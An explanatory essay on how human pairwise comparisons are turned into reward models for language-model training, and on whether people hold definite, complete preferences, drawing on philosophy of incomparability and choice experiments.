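# Whether people have and state a definite, consistent preference in every comparison, and what happens to the inferred reward when they do not

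## How a choice between two options becomes a reward

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices. Most commonly, a person looks at two options and says which is better. Many people do this for many pairs, and a computer then searches for a set of numbers, called rewards, that would account for the answers, with one reward per option. Companies that build chatbots use these rewards to train language models, the programs that write a chatbot's text, to write replies closer to what people prefer.

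A pairwise comparison shows a person two options and asks which is better. It is a forced choice if the person must pick one and cannot declare a tie or decline to answer. Turning the answers into rewards assumes that the person has a definite preference in each comparison, states it, and would state it again tomorrow. These assumptions stem partly from an older problem in economics, that of determining when one number per option can represent what someone wants.

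### When one number per option is enough

Economists describe what a person wants with a preference relation, which records how they rank each pair of options. A ≽ B means that the person considers A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the person strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the person considers the two equally good and is indifferent, written A ∼ B. Any small improvement to one would then make the person prefer it.

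Completeness is the assumption that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity is the assumption that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that the same holds if they consider A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C.

A set of numbers u represents the relation if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Without transitivity, somebody could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The numbers would then have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) larger than itself. Without completeness, there is some pair for which neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so any numbers assigned to this pair imply a ranking that the person does not have.

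On a finite list of options, the two conditions are also sufficient. We can prove this by giving each option a score equal to the number of options on the list that it is at least as good as. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's score is no lower than B's. If A ≻ B, A's score is strictly higher, because A's count includes A and B's does not. Infinite sets of options also need a continuity condition.

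Scores of this kind only show order, so 3, 2, 1 is equivalent to 1,000, 2, 1. To give the sizes of the scores a meaning, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between gambles. They proved in 1947 that someone whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence chooses as if maximising the expected value of a single utility function. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert identifies this theorem as the justification for fitting a single reward to human answers, but he thinks people who compare chatbot replies satisfy essentially none of its conditions.

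### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known use of the idea is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the main early reference is work from 2017 in which people chose between clips of a program playing Atari games, and OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for language models in 2022. The procedure starts with a model that can already follow instructions and then proceeds in three steps.

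A labeler sees a prompt with two responses from the model and marks the better one. Labelers often also mark how strongly they prefer it. Anthropic's early interface, for example, had an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Lambert notes that developers then reduce the mark to one bit, "chosen" or "rejected", before they fit anything to it. The chosen response is not necessarily good, because it was only judged better than one other response, and both may be wrong.

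A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. Developers train it on people's choices so that the response people are more likely to choose gets the higher number.

The language model then trains towards high reward. It writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody looks at these responses one by one, so the reward model has to stand in for the labelers on text they never saw. Because its scores are only a proxy, developers add a penalty for straying. The quantity they maximise is

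average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### Human comparisons in late 2026

In early 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, RLHF drew most of the interest in post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on text. It is now one of several methods. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November talk, Lambert (2026) lists it beside supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards don't require anyone's preference, because a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code to check whether it works.

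For tasks without such a check, developers increasingly write rubrics, lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how an AI judge (a second language model) scores the answer on each criterion and the scores add up to one reward. Some of the human labour has moved to writing these criteria. AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total for this work, according to 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). Mercor, a company that recruits such professionals, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week.

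AI judges also answer pairwise comparisons in place of people, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent, a figure he bases on the old model GPT-4o. His rule of thumb is that human answers are noisy but have little bias, while AI answers are biased but have little noise.

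Lambert calls the exact balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models unknown. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among its post-training material but gives no quantity, and NVIDIA has combined human comparisons with AI feedback in its Nemotron models. Lambert judges that the cheap substitutes have not fully replaced people, and that much of the industry regards its human data as a competitive advantage. Evaluation also still relies on human choices. Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two anonymous models, reached revenue of about $100 million a year in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such tests to companies. So the assumption of a definite human preference probably matters little for a model's mathematics and code, but much more for its tone, style and handling of questions that have no right answer.

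### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that links rewards to choices. The usual one goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, and it has a long record in ranking sports teams. Each option has a positive strength p, and the chance that A wins against B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). An option twice as strong as its rival wins two times in three. Now write each strength as the exponential of a reward, p = exp(r), and divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)):

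P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The prediction depends only on the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). Adding 10 to every reward therefore changes no prediction, and a reward of 5 has meaning only in comparison with other rewards. Economists call the same formula the binary logit model (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

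Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, which means picking the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. In practice they minimise the average, over all comparisons, of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Each choice raises the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses in proportion to 1 − σ(d), where d is the current gap. The rewards therefore change a lot after a choice they made improbable and very little after one they made likely.

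Suppose 100 answers to the same comparison include 73 for A and 27 for B. With d for the reward gap, the log-likelihood is

73 log σ(d) + 27 log(1 − σ(d)).

Its slope is 73 − 100σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = 0.73, so d is the logarithm of 73/27, or 0.99. Choosing A 73 times in 100 therefore implies a reward gap of about 1. An even split implies a gap of 0, 90 in 100 a gap of 2.2, and 99 in 100 a gap of 4.6. With 100 in 100, no finite gap fits best, since a larger gap always makes the observed choices more probable. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the formula also implies that A leads C by 2, so people should choose A over C about 88 times in 100, even if nobody has compared that pair.

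The gap in reward measures how consistently labelers choose A, not how much they care about the difference. A missing comma that every labeler spots can produce a larger gap than a serious matter that splits them 73 to 27.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that developers typically compare each response with only one other, once, so N responses come with N/2 answers. In Arena, by contrast, 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. One answer on its own would send the gap between two rewards to infinity, just as 100 matching answers out of 100 would. The main reason this doesn't happen is that a single neural network scores every response, so each reward also depends on answers about other, similar text. Sun and colleagues assume that a true reward exists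 and varies smoothly, and prove that with enough comparisons the fitted rewards approach the true ones up to an added constant.

On the standard reading, the randomness comes from differences between labelers. Every response has a fixed utility. Each labeler adds a personal bias to it and always picks the response with the higher total, and the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution. The 27 answers for B then come from people whose bias toward B outweighs the gap in utility. The same formula also follows if the randomness arises within each judgement, and there are rival statistical accounts of why one person's choices vary.

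Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. That is true if a developer generates several responses and keeps the top one, but not if the developer trains the model with the penalty β. The ideal solution in that case multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A rather than B by exp(gap/β), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. With β at 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7, and a gap of 2 by about 55. An error in the size of a gap therefore changes the trained model even when the order is correct.

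### What the pipeline assumes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical textbook list of the Bradley-Terry model's requirements: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only differences in reward affect the chance of a choice, and answers are independent of one another and of who gave them. These requirements all concern the pattern of recorded answers. A fuller list has to start before an answer is recorded, with assumptions about the person comparing the two responses.

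- The person has a preference. Someone who cannot rank the two responses, or who had no view until the question came up, violates this. Someone who is indifferent satisfies completeness but still has nothing to report in a forced choice.

- The answer reports that preference. A slip of the mouse violates this, and so does a labeler who follows the employer's instructions against his or her own taste, or who answers strategically to pull the final model in some direction. Recorded answers that differ from the preference they supposedly report are label noise.

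- A repeated question would get the same answer, up to random error. The error must also have the right shape, common when two rewards are close and rare when they are far apart; *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes this as a particular type of structured noise. An answer that depends on which response stood on the left, or on how the question was worded, violates the assumption.

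- The answers fit one order. A cycle violates this, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles to different attributes deciding different comparisons: a labeler might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity, and C over A for brevity.

- Different people's answers can go into one pool. Two groups with opposite preferences violate this. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) counts a single reward for everyone among the method's strong assumptions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the pooled score reflects a rule for weighing people against each other, which the sampling of labelers and the loss function fix without anyone having chosen it. If 73 labelers always prefer A and 27 always prefer B, the fitted gap is about 1, exactly as it would be for 100 people who each lean towards A and waver.

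## Indifference, incomparability and not knowing what one prefers

A labeler who must pick one of two responses may have no preference to report. Both responses may look equally good, or one may be more accurate and the other kinder, and the labeler cannot weigh accuracy against kindness. The labeler may also prefer one but need more thought to realize it. In every case the record shows "A" or "B", just as it would for a firm preference.

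Indecision is the general name for being unable to give a definite answer. A labeler who finds two responses equally good is indifferent. A labeler who cannot weigh accuracy against kindness may find the responses incomparable, neither preferring one nor judging them equal. A labeler who needs more time to decide has a preference but does not know it yet. Of these, only incomparability violates completeness, the assumption that a person either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them.

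Indifference and incomparability are hard to tell apart from choices alone. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) notes that if all of a person's indifferences turned into incomparabilities, the person could go on trading exactly as before. To distinguish the two, one has to change an option slightly and ask again.

### The small-improvement test

In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose that neither career seems better to her, and that the law firm then adds $500 a year to its offer. The argument has three premises:

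1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The legal career with the extra $500 is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra $500 is not better than the musical career.

If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one of them would also be better than the other. By premise 2, the better-paid legal career would then be better than the musical career, which contradicts premise 3. So the original careers were not equally good, and by premise 1 neither was better.

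Premise 2 is hard to dispute, because the two legal careers differ only in pay. Premise 3 depends on $500 being too little to settle a choice between two such different lives. Someone who thinks the person is merely unsure may reject Premise 1, although it looks harmless.

The argument can be about which career is better or about which one somebody prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the version about preferences is older. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published it in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa. This version matters more for preference learning, because a reward model has to predict what people choose.

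In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being torn between them. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gains an eleventh, but someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may remain torn when a dollar is added to the egg.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent incomparability. Suppose people split evenly between a career in law and one in music, and 99 in 100 prefer a better-paid version of the legal career to the original. The model adds the two reward gaps, 0 and 4.6, and predicts that 99 in 100 will also choose the better-paid legal career over music. But if people find law and music incomparable, they may still split evenly between them when law pays better.

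### Why the raise might not settle the choice

Raz himself thought the careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they are not equal, and there is nothing further to find out. There are good reasons for both careers, so the person may take either. Raz also thought that refusing to compare something with other things can be part of valuing it. People offered money to leave their spouse for a month are typically indignant, and he held that someone who would name a price is not capable of the kind of companionship spouses have.

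In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, and neither seems more creative overall. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* describes her argument as one by elimination. She rules out ignorance and other explanations, then concludes that such items are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. If one small step along the line can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics compare this with the old puzzle that if removing one hair never makes a man bald, removing all of them doesn't either.

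A person can prefer one of two careers even when the careers are on a par. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed that two things are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either one. Two labelers could then firmly give opposite answers without either being mistaken, and each could have complete preferences. Gustafsson questions this proposal, arguing that if Chang's reasoning works for value, it also works for preferences.

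John Broome's explanation is vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Piggins and Salles (2007) quote his example, which compares each church in a chain with Stonehenge. St Peter's is more impressive than Stonehenge, and a gospel chapel in Stoke Pewsey is less so. Salisbury Cathedral falls in what Broome calls a "zone of indeterminacy". On this view, premise 1 is indeterminate rather than true of the careers, and the claim that one of them is better is also indeterminate.

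Broome went further and argued that vagueness rules out incomparability. His argument needs a "collapsing principle": if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Several philosophers have produced counterexamples. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Luke Elson defends the vagueness view without the principle, arguing that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of these cases. I find this approach safer, since everybody already accepts that vagueness exists.

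The remaining explanation is that one career is better or the two are equal, and the person cannot tell which. Some defenders point to the limits of what people can know about complicated options. Others argue from language, holding that comparatives such as "better" require one of any two things to be at least as good as the other. Premise 1 is false if one career is better, and premise 3 is false if the two are equal, although both premises sound natural.

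These philosophers wrote mainly about value, not survey answers, but each view suggests how people would answer if they could also choose "equal" or "I cannot say".

| State | First answer | After the $500 raise | After more thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | "Equal" | The better-paid career | No change |
| Incomparability | "I cannot say" | "I cannot say" | No change |
| Parity | Neither button fits well | Neither button fits well | No change, unless the person commits to one career |
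| Vagueness | Hesitant, and may vary | Still hesitant, with a slight lean towards law | Still hesitant |
| Ignorance | "I cannot say" | Usually "I cannot say" | A definite answer, if the missing facts turn up |

Someone who is indifferent between two careers should prefer one of them once it comes with a raise, while someone in one of the other states may still have no preference. More time or information should reveal some of the cases in which people didn't know what they preferred. Answers will hardly distinguish incomparability from parity, because both views agree that neither career is better and differ over whether a relation holds between them. That disagreement matters little for a reward model. It matters a great deal whether more thought would produce a stable answer, because if it would, a developer could obtain a real preference by giving labelers more time.

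### Differences too small to notice

The test relies on the rule that if a person is indifferent between two options, anything they prefer to one they also prefer to the other. This rule can fail when differences are too small to perceive. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker who cares only about taste cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, and so is indifferent within each pair. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

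Luce had developed a theory of such cases in 1956. In his semiorder, every option has a utility, but a person prefers A to B only if A's utility is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and law has utility 0, music 0.6 and better-paid law 1.2. The person prefers better-paid law to law, because the difference of 1.2 is above the threshold. Music differs from each legal career by only 0.6, so she has no preference between music and either legal career. Her answers match all three premises of the small-improvement argument, even though each career has a single utility.

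A second question can expose the difference. Offer a noticeable raise to the lawyer, then separately offer a noticeable raise to the clarinettist, each time against the other career at its original pay. With a threshold of 1, if neither raise settles the choice, then

u(law with raise) ≤ u(music) + 1, and u(music with raise) ≤ u(law) + 1.

Adding the two lines shows that the raises together are worth at most 2. But each raise is noticeable, so each is worth more than 1 and together they are worth more than 2. Because of this contradiction, at least one of the raises must settle the choice in a semiorder. If the careers are incomparable, neither raise might settle it.

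This works only if one threshold governs every comparison. People can compare two salaries to the dollar but two careers only roughly, and a separate, much coarser threshold for careers would again look like incomparability. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, list trouble perceiving differences as one cause of incomplete preferences, along with lack of information and options with many attributes. Gustafsson argues similarly about someone who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston and stays indifferent when the Boston trip costs $1. He argues that this attitude, whatever it is called, exposes the person to the same bad trades as incomparability.

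### Several rankings that must agree

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness, though they assumed it for their theorem. They wrote that it "may even in a way be more realistic" to allow for people who can neither state a preference between two options nor call them equal. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, quote this passage beside the economist Robert Aumann's question, "Is it rational to force decisions in such cases?"

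Aumann dropped completeness from the theorem in 1962. In his account, as Nielsen and Rigotti summarise it, a person has a set U of utility functions instead of one:

A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u(A) is at least that of u(B), for every u in U.

If two of the functions rank a pair differently, the person cannot rank it. *Marginal Utility Matters* describes people in this position as being "of several minds" about a trade-off, and does not treat this as irrational.

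Suppose the person choosing a career cares about pay and fulfilment but hasn't settled how much weight to give each. One of her utility functions gives pay 60% of the weight and the other gives it 40%. Law scores 8 for pay and 4 for fulfilment, and music scores 4 and 8. One point of pay stands for $10,000 a year.

| Option | Pay at 60% | Pay at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Law at $80,000 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Law at $85,000 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
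| Music | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Teaching (5.9 for pay and for fulfilment) | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Coin toss between law at $80,000 and music | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Both functions rank law at $85,000 above law at $80,000, so she prefers the higher salary. But they rank law and music differently at either salary, so a $5,000 raise does not give her a preference between the two. She prefers law only once it pays $100,000, and music only if law pays less than about $66,700. Between those salaries she has no preference.

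The coin toss shows that her preferences still have structure. She cannot rank teaching against law or against music, but she prefers an even chance of law or music to a certain job as a teacher, because both functions put the coin toss above teaching.

Truman Bewley's model has a single utility function and a set of probabilities. A person prefers A to B if A has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set. One of the gambles Nielsen and Rigotti offered paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it was not. Suppose somebody values money at face value and thinks the chance of a verb is anywhere from 20% to 50%. The gamble is then worth between $8 and $11.60. This person would choose the gamble over a certain $7, would choose a certain $12 over the gamble, and could not rank the gamble against a certain $10. A labeler who can't tell whether a medical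 claim in a response is true is in much the same position. Later economists combined the two models, so that a person prefers A to B if A has the higher expected utility under every pairing of a utility function with a probability.

Requiring all the functions to agree keeps preferences transitive but leaves them incomplete. Economists also study "justifiable" preferences, which need the support of only one probability. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) notes that both kinds always satisfy at least one of completeness and transitivity. If one utility function is enough in the career example, the person counts as indifferent between music and law at both salaries but still prefers the higher salary, so her preferences are complete but no longer transitive.

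*Why Not Subagents?* gives an example of incomplete preferences that a single utility function cannot represent by treating "no preference" as a tie. Someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If anchovy tied with both, pepperoni and mushroom would have equal utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni.

One can still look for the complete preference closest to an incomplete one. Nishimura and Ok measure the distance between two preferences by counting, across every possible menu, the options that one preference allows a person to choose and the other does not. For law at $80,000, law at $85,000 and music, the closest complete preference by this count ties music with law at $85,000 and puts law at $80,000 below both. It is wrong only for the choice between music and law at $80,000, where it ranks music higher although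 she has no preference for music. A reward model has to make an error of this kind somewhere.

### Does reason require complete preferences?

If being rational required having complete preferences, incomparability might be a mistake that careful people would correct. The main argument for this requirement is that someone with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

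Suppose the person holds the legal job and can swap it for the musical one. She prefers neither, so she may accept. She can then pay $100 to swap back. The $100 doesn't give her a preference between the two options, so she may accept this too. If she does, she ends up with the job she started with and $100 less. Thornley credits this sequence to Chang.

Her preferences don't force her to make both trades, so nobody could rely on exploiting her. Gustafsson constructs a sequence of offers that does force her, given a principle of caution that a person should not take a route that might leave them with something worse than they could have now and cannot lead to anything they prefer. In this sequence, she has the legal job at the start, knows all the offers in advance, and keeps the job without paying if she refuses every one.

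1. She can pay $100 to keep the legal job and end the offers.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $200 to keep the legal job and end the offers.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap the legal job for the musical one for free and end the offers.
4. If she refuses that too, she can keep the legal job for free or pay $100 to swap it for the musical one.

She reasons backwards from step 4, where she might choose either option because $100 does not settle the choice between the careers. If she refuses at step 3, she therefore risks paying $100 for a musical job she could have had for free, and she cannot end up with anything she prefers to having it for free. So, being cautious, she would accept at step 3. This means that at step 2 she would be choosing between the legal job minus $200 and the musical job, and might choose either. If she refuses at step 1, she therefore risks losing $200 instead of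 $100, again with no chance of an outcome she prefers. So she pays $100 at step 1 for a job she could have kept for free.

In reply, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse, by your own preferences, than one you have already turned down. At step 4 she has turned down the free musical job, so she will not pay $100 for it. At step 2 she has turned down paying $100 for the legal job, so she will not pay $200 for it. The policy removes the risks that made paying the cautious choice, so she can safely refuse the first offer.

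Thornley also argues that the policy never requires her to act against her preferences. Suppose it did, after she turned down A to reach a choice between B and C. The policy rules out B because she prefers A to B, and leaves her with C although she prefers B to C. By transitivity she also prefers A to C. She therefore prefers A to both options, and would not have turned it down if she had known the offers in advance. The proof assumes that she did know them and that her strict preferences are transitive.

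Gustafsson replies that an option she has turned down is a sunk cost. In the two-step sequence, she ends up choosing between the musical job and the legal job minus $100. The original legal job is no longer available, so he thinks it should not affect her choice. Under Thornley's policy, two people with the same preferences and the same two options may have to choose differently because of what they refused earlier.

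The disagreement depends on whether a past refusal can be a reason for a later choice. Defenders of incomplete preferences have several accounts of how it could be, none of which seems stranger than paying $100 for a job one already has. Nien-hê Hsieh observes that a career only succeeds if one sticks with it, so constant switching defeats the reasons for choosing either career. Broome thinks a person is irrational if she endorses both choices at once, but not if she changes her mind and disowns the earlier one. Chang holds that when options are on a par, committing to one of them creates a new reason to stay with it.

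Under Thornley's policy, someone who could trade A for B, and then B for an improved A, may keep the original A and miss a certain gain. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers a rule meant to prevent this, under which the person evaluates whole plans instead of single trades. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, also denies that rationality requires completeness and proposes a choice rule for people whose preferences are incomplete. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, conclude that the small-improvement argument need not threaten rational choice, and that it arguably does so only if preferences are complete. Someone with complete preferences who fits the argument's premises is indifferent between music and the original legal career, but prefers the better-paid legal career to the original and not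 to music, which violates transitivity.

Even if Gustafsson is right, his argument shows only what preferences people ought to have. He does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a sequence of offers, or that everyone has already ranked everything. He treats a preference as a disposition to rank the options when one compares them, much as a calculator can add numbers whose sum it has never stored. Experiments are needed to find out whether labelers have such a disposition for two chatbot responses.

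### Does every choice reveal a preference?

Defining preference as choice guarantees completeness, because everybody picks something. Under this definition, a person who reliably picks A prefers A, and a person who sometimes picks A and sometimes B is indifferent. Thornley objects that people can also pick arbitrarily between options they find incomparable. Mixed choices therefore show at most that the person has no strict preference. One more comparison can rule out indifference too, if the person still sometimes picks B when A is made slightly better.

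Choices from larger menus can also reveal incompleteness. Economists commonly assume the weak axiom of revealed preference, which implies that if a person would accept either law or music when only those two are available, adding a third option cannot make law unacceptable while music remains acceptable. If the third option is a better-paid legal job, the person in the career example would no longer take the original legal job but might still take the musical one, which violates the axiom. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes how Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok replaced the axiom in 2006 with a weaker one that allows an incomplete preference to explain such choices. Pairwise comparisons never offer three options at once, so a reward model's training data contain no evidence of this kind.

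Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, use a stricter definition of preference, under which a person prefers A to B only if the attraction to A lasts over a reasonable period and survives irrelevant changes in how the options appear. Experiments can then test whether preferences are complete, and Cailloux and Destercke judge that they are not. A single forced choice cannot show that somebody has a preference in this sense.

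Researchers have tried to observe incomparability directly in two ways. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer counted options as incomparable when a person would pay a small price to postpone the choice. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, but someone who expects to learn more does, so this method also counts ignorance as incomparability. Nielsen and Rigotti instead let people say that they could not compare two simple money gambles, and people said so in about 3% of comparisons.

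## What people do when they may decline to choose

Economists prefer to study choices with real consequences rather than rely on what people say they would choose. A participant answers many questions, the experimenter draws one at random, and the participant receives whatever he or she picked in that question. Any answer might count, so participants have a reason to answer honestly. But there is no obvious thing to give someone who answers "I cannot say". The participant has to receive something, and whatever it is can tempt people to say they are undecided when they are not.

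If a coin toss decides for people who say they are undecided, people who enjoy leaving things to chance will say so too. Letting people choose later, as Danan and Ziegelmeyer did, also attracts those who hope to learn more first. Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer let participants mark a range of questions as "unsure" but paid them according to a single best guess within that range. At least once, 87% of participants said they were unsure. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues point out in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) that any range containing the same best guess would have paid the same, so participants lost nothing by exaggerating how unsure they were.

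### Paying for a prediction

Nielsen and Rigotti asked participants to compare the word-of-the-day gambles. Participants could prefer either one, rank the two "exactly the same", or say they didn't know. The researchers explained that an algorithm would learn each person's tastes from these answers and use them to choose between two other gambles on that person's behalf. Participants were paid according to that choice. The algorithm would ignore every "I don't know", so people had a reason to report any preference they had and to say they didn't know rather than guess when they had none.

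This incentive is loose, since hardly anyone could work out how an answer would change the payment. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, also object that a participant who would like a coin toss cannot teach the algorithm that preference. Still, people seem to have used the buttons sensibly. When a gamble appeared beside an identical copy of itself, 93% called the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Two quite different algorithms also produced almost identical answers.

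The study had more than 1,300 participants, 639 of them in the main sample. In that sample, 39% said "I don't know" at least once. Those who did gave that answer an average of 3.3 times in 50 comparisons, and nobody gave it more than 17 times, so the overall rate of "I don't know" was only about 3%, compared with 4.5% for ties.

People tended to call gambles equal when the payoffs were similar, and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were far apart. This fits the idea that large trade-offs are harder to judge than small ones. Being unsure about the chance of a verb mattered less. Among people unsure of that chance, 43% were undecided at least once, compared with 36% of those who felt certain. When the researchers told new participants the exact probability, 37% were undecided at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the indecision came from unsettled attitudes to risk.

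The low rate could also mean that people were reluctant to admit indecision. To check, the researchers recruited another 200 people and hid or scrambled the payoffs in some comparisons. In the table, the first amount is the payoff if the word is not a verb and the second is the payoff if it is. The letters x and y stand for undisclosed amounts between $0 and $20.

| Comparison | Preferred one | "Exactly the same" | "I don't know" |
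|---|---|---|---|
| $14 or x, against $14 or x | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| $14 or x, against $8 or x | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| $14 or x, against $14 or y | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| Payoffs written as long sums, first pair | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Payoffs written as long sums, second pair | 39% | 11% | 51% |

In this group, 76% said "I don't know" at least once. Many of those answers reflect ignorance rather than incomparability, because nobody can rank the third pair without guessing x and y. But they show that people will say "I don't know" when they can't decide, so reluctance to say it probably doesn't explain the 3%.

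### Could slips explain the reversals?

The main participants also judged the same 50 pairs under forced choice, some before and some after the version with four buttons. For pairs where they stated a strict preference in the four-button version, they picked the other gamble under forced choice 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti call such a reversal "indirectly revealed" incompleteness, on the theory that the person had no firm preference and didn't realise it. By this measure, 95% of participants had incomplete preferences. Adding those who said "I don't know" brings the total to 98%.

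These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because one reversal is enough to count. Each participant stated about 45 strict preferences. Suppose that everyone had complete preferences but reversed each answer by accident with probability q. The chance of at least one reversal would be

1 − (1 − q)⁴⁵.

This is 99.9% if q is 14%, and still 95% if q is 6.4%. Error alone would therefore put nearly everyone in the "incomplete" group.

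The necessary error rate is not implausible either. If a person makes a mistake with probability e each time, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which equals 14% when e is about 7.6%. When one gamble was obviously better because it paid more whether or not the word was a verb, participants failed to say they preferred it 11% of the time.

People reversed their choices most often in the comparisons where other participants most often said "I don't know" (a correlation of about 0.8), so a constant rate of random error cannot explain which comparisons they reversed. Errors that become more frequent as two gambles get closer in value still could, since people may also say "I don't know" more often in those cases. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they cannot distinguish incomplete preferences from random variation in choice here. The 39% who said they were undecided are much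 better evidence of incomplete preferences than the 98%.

### Does forcing a choice make people less consistent?

If people without a preference have to pick something, their picks may contradict each other. Nielsen and Rigotti had participants compare each gamble with two reference gambles, and the reference gambles with each other, so they could check whether preferences were transitive. They found violations in 4.0% of cases when people had to choose and 1.7% when they could decline. The 1.7% counts only strict preferences. Including violations that involve a tie raises it to 3.3%, which leaves a much smaller difference.

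Nielsen and Rigotti attribute about a third of the forced violations to indecision and indifference, because 29% of them include a comparison that the person had elsewhere called a tie or left undecided. But such a comparison also appears in 22% of the cases without a violation. These figures imply that violations occurred in about 5.2% of cases with such a comparison and 3.7% of the rest. If the 5.2% rate fell to 3.7%, only about 9% of the violations would disappear.

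Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran a more direct test in two experiments with headsets at the University of St Andrews. Participants went through all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets from a set of five models. One group had to choose every time. The other could click "I'm not choosing now" for a small fee, £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, which they paid only if they won a headset and that menu was drawn. Changing an earlier choice cost more than the fee, so unsure participants had a reason to wait rather than guess.

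In the group that could wait, 35% of people did so at least once, and the group put off about one choice in six. Some may have waited to learn more, since participants in the first experiment could try on the headsets before deciding. But participants in the second experiment learned nothing new by waiting, and they deferred about as often. Deferral is not always a sign of indecision, since 58 people in the first experiment paid to put off a "choice" from a menu with only one headset. The researchers excluded these people, which left 86 in the group that could wait, and report that the main results hold when they are included.

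Among people who could wait, 71% made choices that all fitted a single ranking, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. But the people who could wait made fewer choices, so they had fewer chances to contradict themselves. When the researchers simulated people choosing at random from the same menus, about 10% looked perfectly consistent in the group that could wait, and almost none did in the other group. Subtracting these shares leaves 61% against 57%, which narrows the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4.

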